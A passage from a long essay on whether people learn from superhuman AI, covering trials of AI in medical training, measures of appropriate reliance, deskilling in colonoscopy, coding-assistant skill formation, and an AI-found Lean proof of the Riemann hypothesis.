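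He and colleagues also tested whether trainees could reject wrong advice. In the first experiment, trainees using the AI rejected its wrong answers about equally often whether their workshop had included AI (66%) or not (67%). The AI workshop made them less likely to reject correct answers. He and colleagues also report a difference on wrong answers when the AI's answer counts as "cancer" only if it gives cancer a probability of at least 95%. But under that rule, if the AI gives a real cancer an 80% probability, its answer counts as wrong, and a trainee who also says "cancer" counts as having rejected it. This result is therefore poor evidence that the AI workshop helped trainees spot the AI's mistakes.

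*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial that separates recall from transfer more cleanly. The researchers randomly assigned 24 trainees and junior radiologists to learn to detect cleft lip and palate in fetal ultrasound images with or without an AI that marked the relevant structures. Each week for four weeks, participants studied 20 cases and took an exam with the same 200 cases each time, which tested recall, and 100 new ones, which tested transfer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI can help people develop expertise in rare conditions, though the structures it marked were ordinary anatomy.

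Other results are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a 2025 review, describes one trial in which AI training helped students identify hip fractures and another in which it made no significant difference to students reading chest X-rays. Students in the hip trial had practised on 100 cases, and those in the chest trial on 15. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) reports a breast ultrasound trial with 12 trainee radiologists. Those who studied with a computer aid scored 52, compared with 54 for those with an expert teacher and 38 for those who studied alone. These trainees were learning established criteria too. It seems that no trial has yet taught practising doctors a previously unknown sign from an AI, then compared them with doctors who were taught something else, on new cases and without the AI's help.

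One method might teach people even signs that nobody can name. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a network to slightly alter training images, strengthening the features that marked their category, such as the spots on a moth's wing. Novices began with the most altered images, which were easier to sort, and moved on to less altered ones. They then sorted new, unaltered images of moths, skin lesions or bowel tissue. Their margin above guessing was 33–72% larger than that of people who had practised on ordinary images. If guessing would score 25% and ordinary practice led to 45%, a 50% larger margin would mean a score of 55%.

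Experts already recognised all the categories, so this too was a new way to teach existing distinctions. But the learners didn't need a description of what the network had strengthened. Delavari and colleagues used similar images, of altered retinas, to find hypotheses rather than to train people. Ophthalmologists could practise on such images made with one of the stronger networks, then take the test with ordinary photographs. This might show whether people can learn more of what the best networks detect.

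## How does learning to trust an AI differ from learning from it?

The pathologists who learned to spot tumour cells beside fat could do it without the network. In everyday work, doctors usually still have the AI, so they need to judge whether to trust its answer in each case. People can also get better at this, even without learning to do the task themselves. Clara, for example, could learn when to overrule her engine in locked positions without learning how to play them.

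### Believing without the reasons

In a 1985 paper, the philosopher John Hardwig described what he called epistemic dependence. He argued that if A has good reason to think that an expert, B, has good reasons for believing *p*, then A also has a good reason to believe *p*, even if A has never seen B's evidence and might not be able to follow it. Working the matter out alone would usually leave A with a worse-supported belief, so it is sometimes rational not to think for oneself. Experts depend on other experts in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have gathered or checked all of the evidence alone.

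A believes *p* because A has reason to trust B, but A doesn't gain B's evidence for *p*. A can therefore know that *p* without being able to explain why, on Hills's account of understanding, and will have to ask again when a similar case comes up. Clara can be entirely rational in deferring and still get no better at chess.

Hardwig's argument fits an engine less well because his B has reasons that A could in principle ask for and B's colleagues could challenge, while Clara's engine gives none. Her trust therefore rests mostly on the engine's record, which is good evidence only about cases like the ones in it. KataGo had an excellent record when Pelrine began surrounding its rings of stones. Someone who trusted it for that record alone could not have known that rings were an exception.

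### Two measures of reliance

How often people follow an AI doesn't show whether they follow it at the right times. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring this with two fractions. These correspond to *a* and 1 − *b* in the earlier comparison of Anna, Boris and Clara, but they count individual changes of mind, so each person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer.

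relative AI reliance = (switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one) / (cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (right answers kept against the AI's wrong one) / (cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong)

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adopts both measures and leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because these don't clearly show whether the person relied on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists this approach among the field's three main ones, but notes that research on how valid the three are across domains is still limited.

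Suppose a radiologist judges 100 scans as cancerous or benign and then sees an AI's verdicts, which differ from hers on 30 scans. The AI is right about 20 of these and the radiologist about 10. She switches to the AI's answer on 16 of the 20 and keeps her own on 4 of the 10.

relative AI reliance = 16/20 = 0.80

relative self-reliance = 4/10 = 0.40

Someone who switched 80% of the time regardless of who was right would score 0.80 and 0.20, so the radiologist has some ability to tell good advice from bad. But she is right on 16 + 4 = 20 of the disputed scans, the same number as if she had always followed the AI, because she refused good advice four times and bad advice four times.

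The stronger the AI, the harder it is for an expert to do better than by always following its advice. In the earlier example, when only one of Boris and his engine was right, it was the engine in 33 of every 34 cases. Even if Boris caught every one of the engine's errors, he would have to accept about 97% of its good advice in those cases just to do as well as if he had always followed it. An expert who cares only about the final score will therefore almost always defer to such an AI, and will get little practice at judging cases alone.

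### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 that tested whether wrong advice still misleads doctors who have had training in AI and can choose whether to consult it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors.

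The physician Patel, who summarises the results in a newsletter, says the errors affected three of the six cases. The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%. The gap is 11.6 percentage points, although Patel also gives it as 14, presumably after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaffected cases, the gap on the affected three was about 23 points.

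Bad advice may not have caused all of that gap, because the comparison group had good advice on the same cases. Suppose doctors working alone would have scored 75%. Good advice might then have raised one group by 10 points, to 85%, and bad advice might have lowered the other by 13, to 62%. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from each kind of advice.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to improve doctors' reliance on AI directly. It randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT's recommendations either alone or alongside its accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. The ratings averaged the verdicts of three other language models. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors, and the doctors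 who saw the ratings scored significantly higher. These doctors were taught no medicine, but they learned more about when to believe ChatGPT from the other models' ratings.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no sign that explanations helped people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, even though explanations give people something to check. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations did improve appropriate reliance overall, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on how the AI presented its advice.

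### Endoscopists without their AI

Relying on an AI could also change what experts can do without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 expert endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

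In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It was on for some days and off for others. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648) in examinations done with the AI off. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

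This was a before-and-after comparison in which every centre introduced the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The workload, for example, increased. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

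Another of their figures is hard to explain by lost skill alone. With the AI on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, lower than their rate before they had any AI. Randomised trials have found that such systems raise the rate by about eight points. Either the doctors' own detection had fallen so far that the AI could not make up the difference, or a change in the patients or the pace of work had lowered both rates.

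Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but disputed its interpretation. They describe it as skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

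Two later studies found no lasting loss, though neither was randomised. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before | With AI | After |
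|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the AI, but the part of this gain that seemed to last almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. The three who had found growths least often at the start did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The experienced doctors showed no measurable change.

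*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, covers three years at a single centre. Doctors' detection without the AI did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas got better, and the others stayed about the same. The doctors might have done the same without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise enthusiastic editorial, notes that the research team included developers of the system.

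The results may be compatible. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. In that case, the Polish doctors may have been less watchful on days without AI while still knowing what an adenoma looks like.

### Skills that people never gained

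An endoscopist with 27 years' experience could lose a skill and perhaps recover it, but a beginner who relies on an AI from the first day may never acquire it. Researchers need a measurement from before the AI was introduced to detect a loss of skill, whereas they can detect a failure to learn only by comparing beginners who use the AI with people who learned without it. Two randomised experiments made this comparison.

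Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils, none of them experts, at a high school in Turkey. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, with an AI tutor that had safeguards, or with only their books and notes. The tutor used the same model, GPT-4, but was given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

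During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI. The tutor's guardrails prevented the harm, but the large advantage in practice led to no measurable gain in what pupils could do alone. The experiment doesn't show that the tutor's hints made the difference, because the tutor was also more accurate than the plain chatbot, which answered only about half of the practice problems correctly.

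The second experiment is closer to an expert learning something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes them as mostly junior, but 29 had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

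The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the fact that programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

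| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

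The first three groups together averaged about 33% and the last three about 69%, close to the average for programmers without AI. Asking for explanations may have protected learning, but the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups were also very small.

The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people who delegate a task learn less from it. His objections are mostly about speed. Half of the AI group spent much of their time retyping the assistant's code, and excluding them, the AI users were 25% faster. He also argues that faster work brings more chances to learn. A programmer who learns 75% as much from each task learns as much overall by doing a third more tasks. That works only if the extra tasks teach the skills that went unpracticed because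 of the AI, and someone who always hands errors to the AI will not get better at finding them by finishing more projects. Goedecke also points out that the assistant, GPT-4o, was already an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect newer agents to increase the loss in learning, because people can use them without composing a question.

### Why it feels like learning

Some learners can't tell that they have missed something. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored lower on the exam but did not think they had learned less. Those who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam than the others.

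One cause is hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical episodes and told some of them how each had ended. Those who were told judged that ending more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Seeing an engine's move can have the same effect. Once the pawn is on h6, Anna sees the trapped king and feels that she would have found the move. Vazquez Nuñez noticed this in people who use an engine to check whether somebody else has cheated. They see the engine's move, are persuaded by it, and decide that any player might naturally have chosen it.

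Another cause is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Anna can check a forced mate in three by following the given moves and Black's possible replies, but to find it she also has to suspect that there is a mate and pick the first move out of 35 or so. She can't properly check most engine moves, because no short line proves that a quiet move is best. When such a move "makes sense" to her, that only means it doesn't contradict what she already believed. A teacher could test that feeling by sometimes showing her the engine's fourth choice and calling it the first. If it makes just as much sense to her, the feeling is no evidence that she has learned anything.

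Vazquez Nuñez saw a more extreme form while teaching at an online Go school from 2020. The practice games had no prizes or ratings, yet Vazquez Nuñez estimated that about half the students consulted an engine in at least one, and that one in ten did so habitually. Many later talked about it privately. Often they had set out to play normally, got stuck on an annoying move, and glanced at a second screen where the engine was already running. Some wanted to avoid looking incompetent. Vazquez Nuñez was surprised that they still felt in charge. They described the engine as a tool that helped them play their own game, and believed they were thinking and improving.

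*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* also describes an acquaintance of Vazquez Nuñez who had reached the top rank on a Go server and explained in detail how studying with AI had made this possible. Vazquez Nuñez looked through the games and concluded that the acquaintance had consulted an engine in every one. These are one teacher's recollections and estimates, and students who confess may differ from those who don't. But people also use AI against the rules outside Go. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings.

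The illusion isn't universal. In Shen and Tamkin's main experiment, programmers who had used AI rated their own learning lower than those who hadn't, and they had in fact learned less. They gave these ratings after the quiz, where they may have noticed what they didn't know. Go students who never play without the engine don't get that chance.

### Predicting the engine's verdict

Nate Morse, the Go teacher, uses the same engine to check his own thinking, which makes it hard to fool himself. He told Lantz that he starts with a theory, for example that playing a sequence differently would raise KataGo's score estimate by half a point, and then tries it. If the estimate falls by three points instead, he asks himself why, revises the theory and tests it again. He considers it unhealthy to look at the answer first, because "then you can't generate a question". He has also noticed that weaker players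 now declare moves right or wrong far too confidently if KataGo agrees with them.

A player who makes a prediction before seeing the answer can't benefit from hindsight, and has to produce an answer instead of only recognising one. A prediction can also be wrong by a measurable amount, unlike a feeling of having understood. In Morse's example, he expected +0.5 and got −3, so he was off by 3.5 points and could see that he had misunderstood something about that position.

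Written predictions also provide a record of progress. Suppose a player makes forecasts for 40 unfamiliar positions each month, and the average error falls from 2.5 points to 1.5 over six months. If the positions are equally difficult, neither recall nor reliance can explain the improvement. The radiologist in the earlier example could likewise write down her diagnosis before she sees the AI's. She could then calculate both of her reliance scores, and she would keep practising a skill she might otherwise lose.

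No trial seems to have tested whether Morse's routine teaches Go players more than looking at the answers does. The routine is slower, and players patient enough to use it might learn well anyway. It also rewards agreement with KataGo, even where KataGo is wrong. A player who had practised on positions with surrounded rings before Pelrine's games would have become better at predicting KataGo's mistaken judgement that the ring was safe.

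## When mathematicians accept an AI's proof, have they learned its ideas?

Mathematicians are less likely than Go players to learn an AI's mistakes, because a computer can check every step of a proof. But they can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why.

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 shows the difference. Someone who uses a calculator knows that the total is 5,050. Someone else gets the same total by noticing that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The second person can also add 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 99, which is 25 numbers averaging 51, or 1,275, and should see that the method fails for the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, because 1 + 25 and 4 + 16 have different totals. In Hills's terms, both people know *p*, that the total is 5,050, but only the second can use the reason for it.

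Unlike an engine's move, a complete proof does contain the reasons. They may just be in a form that nobody can take in.

### What a computer check establishes

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier steps. An author who doesn't have a proof can write "sorry" in its place and continue. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the Riemann hypothesis was long stated in Lean with "sorry" in place of a proof, so that people could formalise results that assumed it.

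The kernel may have bugs, so users also run a proof through checkers that other people wrote independently, hoping they don't all share a bug (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). A checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed for AI-written Lean code. They cover whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel, but not why the theorem is true.

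A successful check of the code also doesn't show that an explanation published alongside it is correct. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Someone who studied the written proof could therefore have been learning an argument that no computer had checked.

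Mathematicians who accept a checked proof rely on the checkers, not on the AI that wrote it. This is still epistemic dependence, but it has a better basis than Clara's trust in her engine, because the mathematicians have a test of this particular proof, while Clara relies on the engine's record in other positions.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians define the Riemann zeta function by the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extend it to complex numbers *s* where the sum has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even numbers, the function is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. The points with real part 1/2 form the critical line, and the positions of the zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread.

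On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls that likely more than all the Lean code people have written. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof met Buzzard's four criteria and said they looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas".

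Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he has little mastery of some of the theory involved. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he also said he could not produce anything readable and that most of the proof was probably unnecessary. Alpöge, the person closest to the proof, therefore released it before he fully understood it.

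Alpöge could still describe its central idea. Mathematicians had long ago proved an analogous hypothesis about curves, and Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler argument. Stepanov's method counts the points on a curve by constructing a function that has a repeated zero at every one of them. If the function can have at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, and has a zero repeated ten times at each point, the curve has at most 100 points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. In the extracts Mowshowitz gives, Alpöge says the new proof imitates repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or 1,000 for primes up to a million.

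*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a reader's guide to the code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the theorem from it. The estimate takes weighted counts of primes, minus their expected values, and bounds a combination of them over long stretches of numbers by only slightly more than √x. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the combination swing by roughly x^0.6, which at x = 10²⁰ is 100 times √x and would exceed the bound. The same reasoning rules out every zero to the right of the critical line. Zeros come in pairs mirrored across the line, so none lies to the left either.

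### How far the explanations go

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the shorter proof passed every check. The shortening is weak evidence that any person understood the proof, since Claude helped with it. Length is also a poor guide to clarity, since the "readable edition" that Sernau's team also posted is about four times as long, at about 300,000 lines.

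Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used Claude and two other AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to the proof. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the hard estimate and two smaller ones. It reduces the hard estimate to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on work by Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. This derivation also leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. The Lean code proves everything that the two accounts leave out, so the theorem is not in doubt. But both accounts explain why the theorem follows from the hard estimate much better than they explain why the estimate holds, and most of the difficulty is in proving the estimate.

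Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett (2026), *After the heroes*). On the day of the release, Terence Tao listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were and put this result last (Tao (2026), *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

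There may be less to distil from the proof than mathematicians hope. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search and says the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. If that is right, mathematicians may end up like Roycroft, who had correct answers for his chess ending but no method. The link to Stepanov's argument is some evidence against this, because Alpöge could state it in a paragraph and other people can try to build on it.

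An earlier result suggests how quickly that can happen. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ralph Furman published a proof that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line and are simple, meaning not repeated. Claude had found the proof, and Anthropic says the two mathematicians examined the work to understand it. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an improvement to 67.35% by Knausgård from October. The ideas were evidently usable within two months, although it is unclear how much of the later work AI did. The proof of the full hypothesis is two weeks old. Holtz's derivation is an early reworking of its ideas, but using them on a different problem would be stronger evidence that somebody has learned them.

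### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

Two computer scientists, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), got further with another of Claude's proofs. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* deals with two classic problems. 3SUM asks whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, asks for the shortest distance between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Many researchers had assumed that nobody could lower these exponents, and used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard too. The new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

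For a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM would save less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead. The result matters for refuting the assumptions and for the idea behind it.

That idea concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying a grid of N rows and D columns by one of D rows and N columns produces N² entries, but 3SUM and APSP need only some of them. Calculating each one separately takes about D steps. Fast methods calculate all the entries together by repeatedly splitting the work into a tree whose leaves are small multiplications. Claude's algorithm follows only the branches that lead to a wanted entry. This saves work only if the wanted entries share many of their leaves. They share enough when the algorithm uses an identity that Schönhage published in 1981, which Coppersmith built into a method for multiplying matrices in 1982.

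An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm without human input, while working on a task in cryptography. Anthropic then shared it with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who made four main changes:

- They replaced a step that Claude had invented, which converts one problem into another, with conversions that researchers already knew.
- They rewrote the argument without the abstract language of tensors, which tends to hide the pattern of zeros in Schönhage's identity that makes the method work.
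- Claude's version relied on random choices. Theirs solves the main problems without any.
- They turned the algorithm into a data structure, which does some preparation and then supplies any single entry on request. It does not need to know in advance which entries people will want, and it refuted three more conjectures for very thin matrices.

Someone who could only follow the proof line by line would struggle to make these changes. Replacing a step requires knowing what it is for, and building the data structure requires seeing which parts of the calculation don't depend on the list of wanted entries.

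Alman and Vassilevska Williams also say where the idea stops working, which is the mathematical counterpart of rejecting a lure. The idea requires one dimension of the matrix to be very small compared with the other, and it gives no faster way to find four or more numbers that add up to zero. They also explain why CNF-SAT, a standard problem in logic that had also resisted improvement, probably needs different techniques.

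The paper doesn't test what its two authors could do unaided, because they used Claude throughout for help with writing, figures and checking mathematical details. Working with Claude, they also generated algorithms with slightly better exponents, but left these out because they were much more complicated. They credit themselves with the data structure and its link to the three conjectures, but don't say whether Claude suggested any of the other changes.

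Alman and Vassilevska Williams also knew much of the idea already. They say they had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Vassilevska Williams's student Shyan Akmal had written up some of the failed attempts by 2023. After seeing Claude's proof, Vassilevska Williams gave those notes, Coppersmith's 1982 paper and a statement of the three conjectures to two publicly available Claude models. Each refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. Without the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts.

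So the two experts probably learned from Claude only that Schönhage's identity makes the approach work, and why. Like Browne, they had a method that needed one repair. Their quick success doesn't show how long experts would need to understand a proof whose main idea was new to them.

### Signs of understanding

Mathematicians have several ways to tell whether someone has grasped a proof:

- A shorter proof suggests that its author knows which parts do the work.
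- A stronger or more general theorem suggests that its author knows which assumptions the argument needs.
- Use of the idea on another problem is transfer in the ordinary sense.
- In an unaided lecture, the speaker has to answer questions that nobody supplied beforehand.

The first three used to be good evidence because people could seldom produce them without understanding the original. Now an AI can shorten or extend a proof on request, so we can learn little about a person from them unless we know what the AI did. The lecture is still good evidence if the questions go beyond what the speaker could have memorised.

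Anyone who understands the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be able to say where it breaks down for a function that Davenport and Heilbronn described in 1936. That function has the same sort of mirror symmetry as the zeta function but also has zeros off the critical line. An easy first answer is that the argument about counting primes doesn't apply, because their function, unlike the zeta function, is not a product with one factor for each prime. But saying what would go wrong inside the chain of theta lifts requires understanding the hard estimate.

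At least one preprint site already records how much of a result humans understand, separately from whether it is correct. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another of Claude's results, which also overturned a standard assumption about hard problems. The result has a Lean proof, and the site labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

### Is a checked proof enough?

For many purposes, it is enough to know that a theorem is true. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge and Claude proved the version that the test needs, so people can now rely on the test without knowing anything about theta lifts. A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis,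 written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

William Thurston gave the classic statement of the opposing view in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He argued that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one part of it. He thought the unease over the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem came less from doubt that the theorem was true than from a wish to understand the proof. He also described how, early in his career, he had proved many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and other people had left the field. He came to think they had wanted his ways of thinking more than his results. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining how he thought, and that field grew.

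Tao took a similar position in a 2026 lecture that McBurnett quotes. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and eventually finding its "right proof rather than its first proof". In October he proposed a challenge in which people use AI to explore arguments about the zeros of related functions (Tao 2026, *An experimental AI-math challenge*). The aim was for AI to enhance human understanding rather than replace it.

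Thurston's argument was partly practical, since people who understand a proof can use it to find the next one. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many say it has solved chess and Go. If AI can find the next proof without anyone understanding the last one, the practical argument is much weaker, and the remaining reason to understand proofs is that people want to know why things are true. Vassilevska Williams's experiment provides evidence both for and against the practical argument. The public models succeeded only with notes that recorded human understanding of the problem, but the internal model had found the algorithm without them.

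## What does each kind of improvement show about the AI's superiority?

Alman and Vassilevska Williams learned from Claude that an identity published in 1981 makes their old approach to 3SUM work. This shows that Claude found something they had missed, but not how it did so. Claude might have used knowledge they lacked, combined familiar facts in a better way, or just tried more combinations than two people have time for.

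*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* names three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. An engine that finds a forced mate in 12 moves may only have looked at more lines than its opponent. If it gives up a pawn to reach an ending already known to be won, it has combined known facts in a new way. If it reacts to a feature of the board that no human player has noticed, it has knowledge that people lack.

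The study counts both new reasoning and new knowledge as superhuman knowledge, and the two are often hard to separate. For example, provoking a pawn move to prepare a queen sacrifice combines two old ideas, but the combination might deserve its own name. Computing power is different because nobody can teach it to a grandmaster, but Schut and colleagues note that it can still lead to new ideas that people can learn.

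### Speed and quality

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several ways a machine could surpass people. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom compares this advantage to the one people have over other animals. Grace uses the example of baking, where one baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster or by baking a better cake.

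Bostrom was writing about minds that surpass people in general, which a Go engine does not, but the distinction is also useful within a single game. Computing power corresponds fairly well to speed, but new knowledge doesn't show superior quality. A first-year student today knows calculus and Archimedes did not, but this doesn't mean the student has a higher kind of mind, because Archimedes could presumably have learned it from a good teacher. The student would be superior in quality only if they could do something that Archimedes could not have learned to do.

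An advantage in speed can also produce other kinds of advantage. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom's forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is especially good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. Self-play training is a small-scale example, because the network learns chess from moves that search found.

### An engine without its search

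A direct way to find out where an engine's strength comes from is to switch off its search. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that reached 1,658 points when it simply played its network's favourite move, and 3,251 when it made 100,000 searches per move. By the formula, the version without search would score about one point in 9,600 games against the full program. The gains shrink as the search grows. The last tenfold increase added 137 points, enough to score about 69% against the version with 10,000 searches.

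The same work shows that playing strength depends on the network as well as on search. The program's developers also trained a much smaller network to imitate the full one. The small network reached 2,873 points with 100,000 searches per move, while the full network reached 3,114 with 10,000, so ten times as much search did not make up for the smaller network's weaknesses.

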